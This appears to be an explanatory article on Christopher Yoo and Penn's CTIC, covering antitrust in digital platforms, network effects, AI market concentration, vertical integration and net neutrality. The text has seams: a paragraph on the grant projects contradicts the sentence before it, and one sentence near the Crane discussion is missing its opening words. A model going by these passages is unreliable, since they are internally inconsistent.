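# Christopher Yoo and Penn's Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition on antitrust in digital platforms and AI

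## Who are Christopher Yoo and CTIC, and what do they study?

Christopher Yoo is an American legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about how governments should regulate the internet, digital platforms and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He is the founding director of the Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition (CTIC), a research center at Penn's law school. Much of his work concerns antitrust (the law against monopolies and other restraints on competition) and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should not block, slow or favor particular content or applications). In both fields, he has argued for more than two decades that practices that look harmful can also help consumers, and that regulators should usually judge them case by case after they occur.

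Yoo is a professor of law and technology, with secondary appointments in communication and in computer and information science (CTIC, 2026). The University of Hong Kong (HKU) profile *Christopher Yoo* credits him with five books and more than 100 scholarly works. His projects reflect this mix of fields and include a comparison of antitrust law in China, Europe and the United States, and a study of the technical factors that determine how much interoperability is best. Interoperability, the ability of separately made products to work together through a shared interface, is a frequent issue in disputes over platforms.

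At CTIC, Yoo works with co-director R. Polk Wagner, the law school's deputy dean, and academic director Justin (Gus) Hurwitz, a former trial attorney in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The affiliated faculty extend well beyond the law school and include the economist Rakesh Vohra, the computer scientist Michael Kearns and the marketing scholar Pinar Yildirim, along with Herbert Hovenkamp, one of the leading American authorities on antitrust. The center's 2026 calendar included a symposium on governing emerging technologies and roundtables on copyright and on law and computer science. The center also co-sponsored an AI policy conference in Seoul.

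A good part of this work is now about AI. In October 2025, Yildirim published an article on AI and network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Cary Coglianese, a Penn scholar of regulation, and Colton Crum argued for a management-based approach to AI risk in "Leashes, not guardrails". Hurwitz has worked on AI standards with Seoul National University. Yoo spoke on a February 2026 panel about market forces in AI and access to technology. But his only new article in that season's newsletter, written with Wolfgang Briglauer, was about net neutrality in mobile networks.

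### The antitrust background

Most US antitrust cases depend on market power, which the Michigan law professor Daniel Crane defines as the ability to raise prices above competitive levels or otherwise to ignore the usual pressures of competition (Crane 2026). His paper, *Definiendo Mercados Relevantes en Ecosistemas Digitales*, is the Spanish version of an article he first published in a Penn journal in 2024. Courts normally define a market before deciding whether a company has market power. Two products belong in the same market if they are substitutes, meaning that customers move to one when the price of the other rises.

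Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on monopolization, requires both market power and exclusionary conduct, which means keeping rivals out by means other than a better product or price. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), for example, an appeals court found that Microsoft had deceived Java developers into writing applications that depended on Windows. In *Monopolizing Digital Commerce*, Hovenkamp points out that Section 2 is the only antitrust provision that reaches a firm acting entirely alone, and that it requires more market power than the other antitrust statutes do. He rejects the complaint that its text is outdated, except as it applies to competitive injuries in secondary or complementary markets. That exception could matter a good deal in AI, where the company that trains a model may compete with customers who build on it.

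The prevailing test of harm in antitrust is the consumer welfare standard, which judges conduct by its effect on consumers through price, output, quality and innovation. Critics known as neo-Brandeisians want antitrust to serve other ends as well. Competition Policy International published several sides of this dispute in *Hipster Antitrust* (2018). Tim Wu, the law professor who coined the term "net neutrality", proposed a "protection of competition" standard to replace the consumer welfare standard. Yoo contributed "Hipster Antitrust: New Bottles, Same Old W(h)ine?". In "Four Questions for the Neo-Brandeisians", Crane asked whether the problem is bigness or market power, and what principle should settle trade-offs between consumers and everyone else.

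Vertical integration means that one firm operates at two or more stages of supply, such as an AI model and the applications that run on it. The concern, called foreclosure, is that the integrated firm may shut rivals out of an input or a route to customers that they need to compete. The usual defense of vertical integration starts from a result of the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Suppose two monopolists sell products that consumers only use together, production costs nothing, and consumers buy 100 units minus the combined price. If each seller sets its own best price given the other's, both charge about 33, so the pair costs about 67 and consumers buy about 33 units. A single owner of both products would charge 50 for the pair and sell 50 units. Consumers would pay less, and total profit would rise from about 2,222 to 2,500. But the example assumes that each stage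 already has a monopolist and that no rival is trying to enter, while foreclosure is a concern in markets where a rival might try.

Regulators can deal with such risks by setting rules in advance for what firms may do (ex ante rules) or by judging conduct case by case after it occurs (ex post enforcement). A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is an ex ante rule, while a duty to drive safely is closer to ex post enforcement. The speed limit is easy to know and enforce, but it also applies to a careful driver on an empty road. The duty to drive safely fits the circumstances better, but drivers are less sure what it allows until a court decides.

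The European Union's Digital Markets Act put large platforms under ex ante rules after more than 15 years of case-by-case investigations, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Digital Antitrust Regulation* (2025) from ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of such laws. For the United States, Hovenkamp (2021) asked whether antitrust's focused, litigation-driven approach is enough for platforms or they need more pervasive public control. In *Antitrust Enforcement, Regulation, and Digital Platforms*, William Rogerson and Howard Shelanski favor light-handed rules for particular industries as a complement to antitrust suits.

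In AI, these questions arise along a supply chain with roughly four layers. Chipmakers supply the processors. Cloud companies install them in data centers and rent out the computing power. Developers use that power, and large stores of data, to train foundation models, large models that can support many uses. Application companies then build products such as coding assistants or customer-service agents on those models. Some firms work at several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud business, trains models and sells applications. *Research Programs*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank in Oregon, describes the resulting concern that integrated incumbents could use their control of computing power and data to entrench themselves in AI markets.

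### The Economics of Digital Services grants

CTIC's largest organized effort on platforms began in October 2020, when it launched the Economics of Digital Services initiative with Penn's Warren Center for Network & Data Sciences. Yoo and Vohra led the initiative, which focused on new forms of vertical integration among digital companies and their growing reliance on data and algorithms. According to the Warren Center's *Economics of Digital Services Inaugural Research Symposium*, its purpose was to provide a stronger foundation for deciding the proper scope of antitrust enforcement and regulation. Speakers at the launch event included Shelanski and Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law alongside the Justice Department.

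CTIC's *Announcing the Economics of Digital Services Grant Recipients* lists nine projects in the first round. Juan Camilo Castillo studied competition in cloud computing. Hanming Fang and Soo Jin Kim studied "data neutrality" and market competition, and Liad Wagman examined how technology releases in the app ecosystem affect consumers. Joan Calzada, Nestor Duch and Ricard Gil studied how search engines affect the news media. The other five projects covered the economic value of data, ad-blocking and anti-tracking tools, the macroeconomics of digital advertising, big data in small businesses, and smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically).

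The researchers presented their work at a symposium in September 2021, and further symposia followed in September 2022 and 2023. CTIC released a first set of papers in October 2021, on the role of data in platforms' business strategies and its implications for antitrust, and a second set a year later. Vertical integration was one of the two themes, but it appears in none of the nine original titles. So the first round seems to focus more on me-too theories of data and advertising than on directly testing Yoo's position on integration.

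These were new studies, so "me-too" is the wrong word for them. Most of them dealt with data and advertising, and their titles do not indicate that they tested whether integration helps or harms consumers.

### The 2024 platform issue

The Journal of Law & Innovation (2024), a Penn law journal whose annual symposium is a regular CTIC event, devoted an issue to antitrust and platforms. It opens with the nine-page *Antitrust at a Crossroads* (Massarotto and Yoo, 2024), which presents digital platforms as a challenge for antitrust. The longer articles address what counts as competition, whether to regulate in advance, and what a court should do once it finds a violation.

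Crane writes about the first of these. He argues that courts miss important rivalries when they look only for substitutes, and he describes three. Google and Facebook may sell advertising to the same customers even though users do not treat search and social media as interchangeable. Apple and Amazon fought over electronic books, largely over whether the value would lie in the tablet or the bookstore, and each tried to turn the other's product into a cheap commodity. Java posed a similar threat to Microsoft because, although it could not replace Windows, it could have made developers indifferent to which operating system a customer used.

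The third rivalry is over capabilities, and AI is Crane's main example. Companies race to build general technologies before they know what they will sell. Crane imagines two firms developing AI-driven systems for atomically precise manufacturing. If they merged, a court would struggle to define the market, because the first product might be dish soap or cars, and the firms might never license the technology. The Clayton Act, which covers mergers, fits this case badly because it refers to effects in a "line of commerce". Crane sees more room to act under the FTC's power over "unfair methods of competition". He suggests using competition for the same talent, overlapping patents, and the companies' internal lists of their biggest threats as evidence of rivalry.

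Jonathan Baker, another antitrust scholar, objected that existing doctrines such as potential entry might already cover these cases. Crane replied that the label matters little, but that potential entry would not have described the threat from Java, because its developers were not about to enter the operating system market.

that reply persuasive as far as Java goes, though Crane's list of evidence comes without thresholds, which would leave judges a lot of discretion. His wider view of rivalry also cuts both ways. It could bring more conduct within the law's reach, and it could help a large firm show that it faces more competitors than its market share suggests. Stucke and Ezrachi (2025), in *Ecosystems, Antitrust Errors & the Numerator Bias*, start from a similar complaint about narrow markets and draw only the first conclusion: they see an enforcement gap that lets the largest technology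 firms distort competition across whole ecosystems of connected products.

D. Daniel Sokol and Bo Zhou are wary of regulating in advance. Maryland Smith's *Will Banning Self-Preferencing in Digital Markets Help or Hurt?* (2024), a university summary of their article and a companion study, focuses on bills in Congress that would stop platforms from favoring their own products. If a store had to list each shopper's best match first, the seller listed first would face customers who already suit its product, and could raise its price. The seller listed second would have a similar incentive, so the two would compete less directly. This prediction is based on incentives rather than on prices observed after a ban. Zhou accepts that the agencies are right to look into large platforms but warns against hasty decisions that are nearly impossible to reverse.

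In *Structural Antitrust Relief Against Digital Platforms*, Hovenkamp (2024) recommends that courts first consider injunctions against the harmful practice, then "quasi-structural" relief such as interoperability orders, and breakups only as a last resort. He favors this order partly because he thinks monopoly breakups have a poor record. Networks are riskier to split, but duties to share data or interconnect are often easier to design for them. However, a court has power only over the parties to the case, and a sharing order may need the cooperation of others. In an earlier essay, Hovenkamp (2023) wrote that a breakup requires proof of conduct that only a structural change can fix, and proof that the new structure will be better.

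Hovenkamp, Sokol and Zhou are all cautious about sweeping intervention, but Hovenkamp's caution applies to the choice of remedy after a court has found a violation, and it leaves room for compulsory interoperability. Crane would change an earlier step, deciding who competes with whom. Three of these four authors work outside Penn, and CTIC's own faculty don't share a single doctrine either, so Yoo's case for restraint is his own rather than the center's. Coglianese writes about how to design AI regulation, while Hurwitz's recent work includes a Supreme Court brief supporting CoStar, a real-estate data company, in its antitrust dispute with a rival.

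### Funding and independence

The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, a philanthropy that supports journalism and the arts, funded the Economics of Digital Services initiative with a $350,000 grant. Penn Law's *CTIC receives $350,000 grant from John S. and James L. Knight Foundation* describes the grant as general support for work on digital vertical integration and the advantages of scale, and quotes Yoo's hope for an "analytically sound assessment" of how to regulate digital services. The announcements name no corporate donor to the project. They do not cover the rest of CTIC's income, so they don't show whether technology or telecommunications companies support the center in other ways.

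The Daily Pennsylvanian reported that Knight also committed $5 million over five years to a separate Penn center on media, technology and democracy, with Yoo and the social scientist Duncan Watts as principal investigators. Penn's schools and its public policy center matched that sum.

Yoo and Hurwitz also have ties to ICLE, the Oregon think tank. ICLE's *Christopher Yoo on the Center for Media, Technology, and Democracy* calls Yoo an academic affiliate, and a Federalist Society profile lists Hurwitz as ICLE's director of law and economics programs. These ties are useful to know about when ICLE and CTIC scholars take the same side in a dispute, though they are not evidence that anyone was paid to reach a particular conclusion. Crane discloses past legal work for Google in the article that uses Google as an example, and adds that his hypothetical facts imply no view on any actual case.

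## Do network effects lead to monopoly in platforms and AI?

Network effects can lead to monopoly, but they often don't. A service with more users is more useful, so new users choose it, which makes it more useful still, and this can continue until rivals can't attract anyone. In *Network Effects in Action* (2020), Yoo argues that monopoly is only one possible outcome, and that anyone bringing an antitrust case should have to prove it with evidence from the particular market.

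### How much is a larger network worth?

The strength of the loop depends on how quickly value grows with the number of users, n. Yoo compares four formulas. Under Sarnoff's Law, every user adds the same value, which suits advertising, where a company only cares how many people it reaches. Under Metcalfe's Law, value is proportional to the number of possible pairs of users. Two users make one pair, four make six, and eight make 28. Reed's Law uses the number of possible groups instead. Under Zipf's Law, a user's second most valuable connection is worth half as much as the first, the third is worth a third as much, and so on. These fractions add up to roughly log n for each user, or n log n for the whole network.

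Suppose an incumbent has 10,000 users and an entrant has 1,000. Someone choosing between them cares about the value to one user, so we divide each network's total value by its number of users. Under Metcalfe's Law, the value per user is 4,999.5 for the incumbent and 499.5 for the entrant, a ratio of about 10. Under Zipf's Law, with base-10 logarithms, the values are 4 and 3, a ratio of 1.33.

| Formula | Value of the whole network | Incumbent's value per user, relative to the entrant's |
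|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff | n | The same |
| Zipf | n log n | 1.33 times |
| Metcalfe | n(n − 1)/2 | About 10 times |
| Reed | 2^n | A number more than 2,700 digits long |

An entrant might overcome a ratio of 1.33 with a better product or a lower price, but a ratio of 10 is much harder. The result for Reed's Law is absurd, which suggests that the formula can't hold literally for large networks. Metcalfe warned that his own law might overstate the value of very large networks.

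Metcalfe's formula also assumes all connections are equally valuable. Yoo cites evidence that the average American called only five people more than once in a month, and that the average Facebook user exchanged personal messages with at most six. So an entrant can start with a small group of people who care about reaching each other. Someone who wants a ride in Philadelphia gains nothing from drivers in Phoenix. The restaurant-booking service OpenTable succeeded only after concentrating on four cities. American Express handled more than a quarter of US credit card transactions with 88% fewer cardholders than Visa and MasterCard, because it targeted customers who spent more.

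Yoo next argues that a person who switches networks makes the new network more valuable to its members and the old one less valuable to those who stay, and usually ignores both effects. Suppose Ann would lose 2 by switching, members of the new network would gain 10 and members of the old one would lose 3. Ann stays, although society would gain 5 if she moved. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner call this "excess inertia". Now suppose Ann would gain 5, the new network's members would gain 3 and the old network's members would lose 10. Ann moves, although society loses 2, which is "excess momentum".

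Yoo concludes that we can't determine from theory alone whether users switch too slowly or too quickly. This seems right, but it leaves open whether an entrant can attract its first users. While the entrant has few members, even a user who ignores everyone else has good reason to stay with the larger network. Momentum helps the entrant mostly after it is reasonably large.

The formal models in which network effects cause harm generally assume that the market is already concentrated. If five equal networks compete and one refuses to connect with the others, its users lose access to four-fifths of the market, so it has a strong reason to interoperate. Two equal networks might instead each try to win the whole market. But this argument does little to ease concerns about search or social media, where one company was already far ahead when the government sued.

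Other features can weaken the loop even in a concentrated market. Multihoming means using several competing services at once, as people do when they keep both Uber and Lyft on their phones, so joining one network doesn't require leaving another. Software that converts files or messages has a similar effect. Word could open WordPerfect documents, which helped Microsoft win over WordPerfect's users. Product differentiation also helps when people care more about what a service does than about its size. If a group values its preferred design at 10 and would gain only 6 from joining a larger network, it stays where it is. Apple's computers survived alongside the more numerous IBM-compatible machines partly for this reason.

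### The evidence from older platforms

Tests of the formulas have produced mixed results. Metcalfe found that Facebook's growth fit his law better than Zipf's, and researchers who used data from Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent agreed. But a study of the market value of 38 public companies favored Zipf's Law. Some of the evidence Yoo reports on social networks therefore supports Metcalfe's Law, which gives incumbents a large advantage.

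His stronger evidence concerns product quality. A study of 19 personal computer products and services found that market leaders changed often, usually because a rival had a better product. Network effects mattered less than quality, but they could delay a better product's success. Similarly, in video recorders, VHS overtook Betamax, which had launched first, and two studies credit VHS's early success to better features. The same studies found that network effects became important later, a qualification Yoo mentions only in a footnote.

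Yoo also points to Google's victory over AltaVista and Facebook's over Myspace. Both newcomers had better products, and both arrived while many people were still joining the market. Yoo treats rapid growth as one reason early leads don't last. By the same reasoning, leads should last longer once growth slows, and Google and Facebook did then stay ahead for well over a decade.

Two 2019 reports, one from the University of Chicago's Stigler Center and one written for the British government by a panel led by the economist Jason Furman, put more weight on this later period. *Does Antitrust Have Digital Blind Spots?*, a law review article, describes the main theme of the Stigler report and similar work as a move toward "winner-take-all" or "winner-takes-most" markets, in which network effects, data and economies of scale keep rivals out. At the start of his chapter, Yoo acknowledges that such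 reports recognized that network effects are ambiguous, but he objects to their emphasis. In the conclusion, he accuses them of trying to "equate network effects with market failure", a stronger charge than his own account supports.

### Data feedback and the Google search case

A search engine can improve as more people use it, even though it doesn't connect them to one another. The company uses clicks to learn which results were helpful and improve its rankings, and better results attract more users. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a similar loop for AI, but also describes parts of the AI industry as highly competitive.

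The importance of this loop was a central dispute in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Before the judge ruled, Yoo (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Generative AI's Potential Impact on Online Competition*. An expert witness for Google ran an experiment and attributed only 3% of the quality difference between Google and Microsoft's Bing to Google's greater scale, a finding the government contested. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a co-founder of the rival search engine Neeva, conceded under cross-examination that Neeva could profitably provide high-quality results with only 2.5% of the market.

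The 3% is an estimate of how much of Google's quality advantage comes from scale, while the 2.5% is the market share that one rival thought it needed. Even if both figures are right, a small search engine has to reach 2.5%, and Neeva closed its search engine in 2023.

Yoo then asks whether generative AI could make old search data less important, since developers train language models mostly on text that is in principle available to anyone. Microsoft had told investors that AI would make Bing a stronger rival to Google, but its witnesses testified that AI couldn't replace user data. Google cited Microsoft's optimism in its defense, while the government accused Google of holding back its own AI search product to protect its monopoly. Some early studies suggested that AI had increased Bing's traffic, but market shares stayed fairly stable in the second half of 2023. Yoo leaves the factual question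 open and urges courts to consider how AI might change competition, rather than looking only at the past.

In August 2024, in *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search. He found that user data improves search at every stage, and that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. Google's payments to Apple and others for default placement had helped deny rivals the scale they needed. Mehta also found that generative AI had not yet removed the need for user data. On the question Yoo had left open, Mehta mostly sided with Microsoft's witnesses. The case is also a reason not to rely on multihoming to prevent monopoly, since Google had about 90% of the market even though anyone can use Bing and Google on the same day for free.

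AI had much more influence on the remedies decision of September 2025. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement, although he banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified rivals. In Silicon Flatirons' *To Have and Have Not* (2026), the transcript of a Colorado conference, Howard Shelanski says the judge allowed the payments because AI companies might soon be able to outbid Google for those defaults. Shelanski, who disclosed that he had advised OpenAI during this part of the case, asked whether Google's new agreements might prevent that competition from developing. The decision is close to Yoo's advice to look forward, but the order to share data only makes sense if scale still matters. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

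In the FTC's case against Meta, Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that the agency had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly in social networking, largely because TikTok and YouTube now competed for the same users' time. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The ruling fits Yoo's view that a differentiated product can compete despite an incumbent's network. But because it addressed current market power, it didn't establish that network effects had always been weak or that they would be weak in other markets.

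### Yoo's case for waiting on AI

At the Silicon Flatirons conference in February 2026, Yoo argued that it was too early to regulate competition between AI models. The first company in any new market has a 100% share, so early shares are a poor guide to the mature market. If 95% of potential customers haven't adopted the product yet, even a small rival can compete for them. OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves new companies that had overtaken much larger ones.

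The 95% figure was only an illustration, and adoption was already further along. Goldstein and Salib (2026) report in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million users, about one in nine people in the world. Most people were still uncommitted, but their share was shrinking quickly. Two other panelists raised related objections. Elettra Bietti, a law professor at Northeastern University, worried that incumbents would gain power faster than regulators could respond. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy work at Vanderbilt University, thought that the current number of competitors mattered less than whether a new company with a better method could still enter the market.

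Yoo also argued that adding a second and then a third competitor brings large price benefits, and that adding more brings smaller ones. A standard model supports part of this. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two monopolists, that production costs nothing and the number of units consumers buy is 100 minus the price. Now, though, the firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to supply. A monopolist charges 50. With two firms the price falls to about 33, with three to 25, and with four to 20. Each added firm lowers the price by less than the one before, but three firms achieve only half of the possible fall from 50 to zero. If the firms instead compete by undercutting each other's prices, two are enough to push the price down to cost.

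### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may fit this description. Training a model is expensive but answering another question is cheap, and a popular model also yields more user data.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) worry about concentration but describe a very competitive market. By September 2024, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals a year earlier. Human judges comparing answers from the two top-ranked models preferred the leader's only about 52% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. But market share was much more concentrated than quality. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which both relied on OpenAI's models, together had 69%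 of the market.

They worry that the market could come to support fewer developers, because spending on computing power for the leading models had been roughly tripling each year. The market was growing too, and they considered it unclear which would grow faster. They think network effects are much weaker in AI than on social platforms, because one ChatGPT user gains little directly from another. They also think user data isn't the main source of improvement. But they add that a lab with a better model can use it to do research and write code, which helps the lab build the next model sooner. If further progress doesn't become too difficult, the leader could keep pulling away.

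Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of catching up falls quickly. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, so it falls to an eighth in two years. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train a better model in late 2024. Critics pointed out that the DeepSeek figure leaves out earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib answer that others can now reuse the results of that research.

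Their other cost argument compares the cost of training with the size of the market. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to serve all its users, who pay $13 billion (roughly OpenAI's situation in 2025, by their figures). One firm could serve everyone for $6 billion. Two firms that each trained a model and split the users would spend $7 billion in total. The market is formally a natural monopoly, since one firm can serve it for less than two can, but two firms could easily survive on $13 billion in revenue.

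On data, Goldstein and Salib point to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends more on good problems and reliable ways to check answers than on records of what users typed. They accept that user data could matter again as developers train models for practical work that is hard to simulate. They leave chips, cloud computing and vertical integration out of their analysis, so their conclusion covers only the models.

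Penn marketing scholar Yildirim asks how AI affects the network effects of other platforms, the subject of *On Artificial Intelligence and Network Effects* (2025). In an interview for PYMNTS's *AI May Redefine What Makes Platforms Competitive*, Yildirim said that AI strengthens some network effects but replaces others, which weakens the link between user numbers and market power. For example, a new question-and-answer site once needed thousands of volunteers before it was useful, but a language model could now write many of the answers. This supports Yoo's doubts about equating size with power, although the new site would depend on the model's supplier.

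### Nvidia, Google and the missing profits

The market for AI chips is far more concentrated than the market for models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-center graphics processors, the main chips for training AI, in early 2024. At Silicon Flatirons, Yoo offered luck as an explanation, since the chips Nvidia had designed for computer graphics happened to suit first blockchain and then AI. High profits attract competitors such as AMD, and Yoo warned that regulators who took those profits away would remove rivals' reason to enter the market.

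Luck probably helped Nvidia, but the company also spent years building CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. The more programs developers write for CUDA, the harder it is for them to switch, which is a network effect. Yoo did say the better question was how long Nvidia's position would last. Google's own AI chips are one sign that large companies can challenge it.

Yoo also reported that people in Silicon Valley saw Google as "behind and really struggling". Google did start late. Korinek and Vipra recount that the rapid rise of language models caught its labs by surprise. But in the summer of 2024 a Gemini model briefly led the ranking they use, and Goldstein and Salib count Google among four companies that have had a plausible claim to the best model in recent years. Google's recovery supports Yoo's broader argument that early positions are hard to interpret, but it also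 shows that a large incumbent can catch up with newcomers.

His remark that "no one's making money" is more accurate for model developers, if he meant profit. Goldstein and Salib cite a March 2026 report that put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $25 billion, and they note that the leading developers were still losing large sums. The remark was never true of Nvidia. Losses also don't show that a market will stay competitive. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

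The record on entry is also mixed. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-ranked models. But in 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of another young developer, Inflection AI, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. In February 2026, the moderator of the Colorado panel named only three dominant systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

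## Why does Yoo defend vertical integration and oppose net neutrality rules?

Yoo defends vertical integration because he thinks it usually lowers costs and prices, and that it harms competition only where a market is concentrated and hard to enter. He opposes net neutrality rules because, in his view, they protect competition among websites and applications, which is already strong, and discourage competition among the networks that carry them, which is weak.

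### When does vertical integration help?

Cournot's two monopolists sold their products side by side, but a similar problem arises when one monopolist supplies another. For example, suppose consumers buy Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q, the upstream firm spends 20 to make each unit, and there are no other costs.

The downstream firm pays a wholesale price, w. Its profit is (100 − Q − w)Q, which is highest when Q = (100 − w)/2. The upstream firm knows this, so it chooses w to maximize (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which gives w = 60. The downstream firm adds a markup of 20, so consumers pay 80. An integrated firm would maximize (80 − Q)Q and charge 60.

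| | Two separate monopolists | One integrated firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price to consumers | 80 | 60 |
| Units sold | 20 | 40 |
| Total profit | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Consumer surplus | 200 | 800 |

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. In this case, integration benefits both the firms and their customers.

The main omission, as in Cournot's example, is foreclosure, since no rivals depend on the upstream firm. The two firms might also solve the problem without merging. The upstream firm could sell at its cost of 20 and collect a fixed fee, and the downstream firm would then choose a price of 60 on its own.

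Now suppose that many downstream firms compete and resell at the price they pay. The upstream monopolist can charge them 60, sell 40 units and earn the full 1,600, so it would gain nothing by taking over their business. Economists call this the one-monopoly-rent theorem. If a downstream firm's invention makes each unit worth 10 more to consumers, the monopolist can raise its price to 65 and earn 2,025. Yoo (2006) applies this reasoning to internet providers in *Network Neutrality and the Economics of Congestion*. Better websites and applications make a connection more valuable, so a provider normally has good reason to welcome them.

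Yoo accepts that the theorem has exceptions, but he says the models behind them assume markets both concentrated and protected by barriers to entry. Otherwise, customers who dislike what an integrated firm does can go elsewhere. He adds that integration can save money in ways unrelated to markups. For example, a company that builds equipment for a single customer risks that customer demanding a lower price once the equipment is built. Common ownership or an exclusive contract reduces that risk. In *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted savings of this general kind as a justification for restrictions on dealers, and antitrust law became much friendlier to vertical arrangements.

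Yoo argued that US broadband didn't meet his conditions for harm, using a standard index of concentration that adds up the squares of firms' market shares. Four firms with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market score 3,000. He calculated that US broadband scored only 1,110 in September 2005, well below the 1,800 at which vertical mergers became a concern under federal guidelines.

This result depends on treating the whole country as one market. Yoo's reason is that a website needs enough users nationwide and can survive without those in any particular city. But a household can buy only from the networks that reach it, and a town with two equal providers scores 5,000. The national figure helps to show whether a website could survive if one provider blocked it, but Yoo also relies on that provider's customers to punish bad behavior by leaving, and the figure doesn't show whether they could.

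### Yoo's case against net neutrality rules

The debate began with Wu's *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination* (2003). Yoo replied in *Beyond Network Neutrality* (2005) that net neutrality advocates were focusing on the wrong problem. The most concentrated part of the internet is the "last mile", the connection between a provider's network and its customers. Yoo thinks policymakers should mainly try to bring more competitors into that market.

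Yoo argues that if net neutrality rules make all networks offer the same service, they can compete only on price and size, which favors the largest. He proposes "network diversity" instead. Three networks might coexist if one specialized in email and web browsing, another in secure online commerce, and a third in calls and video, where delays matter more. When he debated Tim Wu in *Keeping the Internet Neutral?* (2007), he gave the example of DirecTV, whose exclusive package of football games helped it compete with cable.

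Home broadband did not develop this way. Most households still buy one general-purpose connection for everything. The closest thing today is probably network slicing, in which a 5G operator divides its network into virtual networks with different speeds and delays. Slicing gives customers more variety but doesn't add a competing network.

Yoo's other main argument is about congestion. When a network is busy, each person's use slows down everyone else's. In theory, providers should charge users for the delay they cause, but this was hard in 2006 because a ten-minute internet call could require tens of thousands of records, and the right price would change with the traffic. A flat monthly fee is simpler, but light users then subsidize heavy ones.

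As a compromise, Yoo suggests something like the tolls that once paid for British lighthouses. Owners couldn't easily charge passing ships, so they collected money at nearby ports, since ships that entered a port had probably used the light. Similarly, a provider could restrict or charge more for activities that tend to use a lot of capacity, such as file sharing. It could also give priority to traffic that can't wait. In the 1980s, file transfers slowed the National Science Foundation's network, a forerunner of the internet. Its operators couldn't add capacity immediately, so they gave priority to people typing at terminals.

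Yoo argued that regulators should allow such experiments until someone could show harm to competition, though he didn't claim that any particular restriction was best. He also said restrictions would not be justified where metering was cheap. That concession weakens his argument today, since mobile companies routinely sell data by the gigabyte and can charge heavy users without checking which applications they run. But under a monthly allowance, data costs the same at busy and quiet times, so metering doesn't fully solve the problem.

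After Yoo had mostly finished the research for the 2006 article, the cable industry's trade association hired him as a consultant on related issues. He disclosed this in the article and said the views were his own.

### How did Wu, Frischmann and van Schewick reply?

Wu agreed that some discrimination is useful, but thought Yoo paid too little attention to the harmful kind. Suppose a telephone company earns $30 a month from a customer's phone line, and an internet calling service offers the same thing for $5. In theory, the company could let the customer switch and charge $25 more for the internet connection. Wu thought companies would rather block the new service than change how they make money, and some already had. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, stopped a small telephone company called Madison River from blocking internet calls.

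Yoo accepted a narrow rule that would stop integrated providers from blocking services that compete directly with their own. He saw no need for a broader one because a telephone company that doesn't sell video has no reason to block streaming video. But in the same debate, he predicted that telephone companies would soon sell video. Under his rule, regulators would have to keep revising the list of protected services as providers entered new markets.

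Wu also worried about favoritism. If AT&T made Yahoo's search engine load faster than its rivals, users might choose it for its speed rather than the quality of its results. Yoo would usually allow such deals under antitrust's "rule of reason", which requires a challenger to prove that a particular practice harms competition. He compared paid priority to FedEx, whose customers gladly pay more for overnight delivery. Wu answered that a provider that sells priority has a reason to keep ordinary service scarce, because customers wouldn't pay for priority if ordinary service had no delays.

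Economic models don't settle this dispute. The Quello Center's *Understanding the Economics of Net Neutrality*, which summarizes one review, reports that priority service can make things better or worse, depending partly on how much providers and content companies invest in reducing congestion.

Barbara van Schewick, in *Towards an Economic Framework for Network Neutrality Regulation*, argues that even the threat of discrimination reduces innovation, because developers have less reason to create an application that a provider might later block. In *Point/Counterpoint*, an exchange with the computer scientist David Farber, she describes someone who tries a new application and finds that it doesn't work. Most people would give up and perhaps blame the application, without learning that their provider had blocked it. This is a good objection to Yoo's reliance on switching, because customers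 can't punish a provider for something they don't know about.

In *What Can Antitrust Contribute to the Network Neutrality Debate?*, Yoo (2007) recommends that antitrust agencies concentrate on disclosure and consumer education, because he doubts that courts can supervise access to networks. Disclosure would help customers who can choose another provider, but it would do little for those who can't.

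In *Network Neutrality and the Economics of an Information Superhighway*, Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova, and van Schewick accuse Yoo of using economics selectively. They say he concentrates on the congestion users cause and barely considers the benefits they create for others. Yoo assumes that network owners can capture these benefits through their prices. But if someone uses the internet to publish free medical advice, for example, many of the people who benefit will be customers of other networks, or won't be online at all. Frischmann and van Schewick also argue that Yoo relies on the Chicago School, which generally sees little harm in vertical integration, and neglects later work on how it can cause harm.

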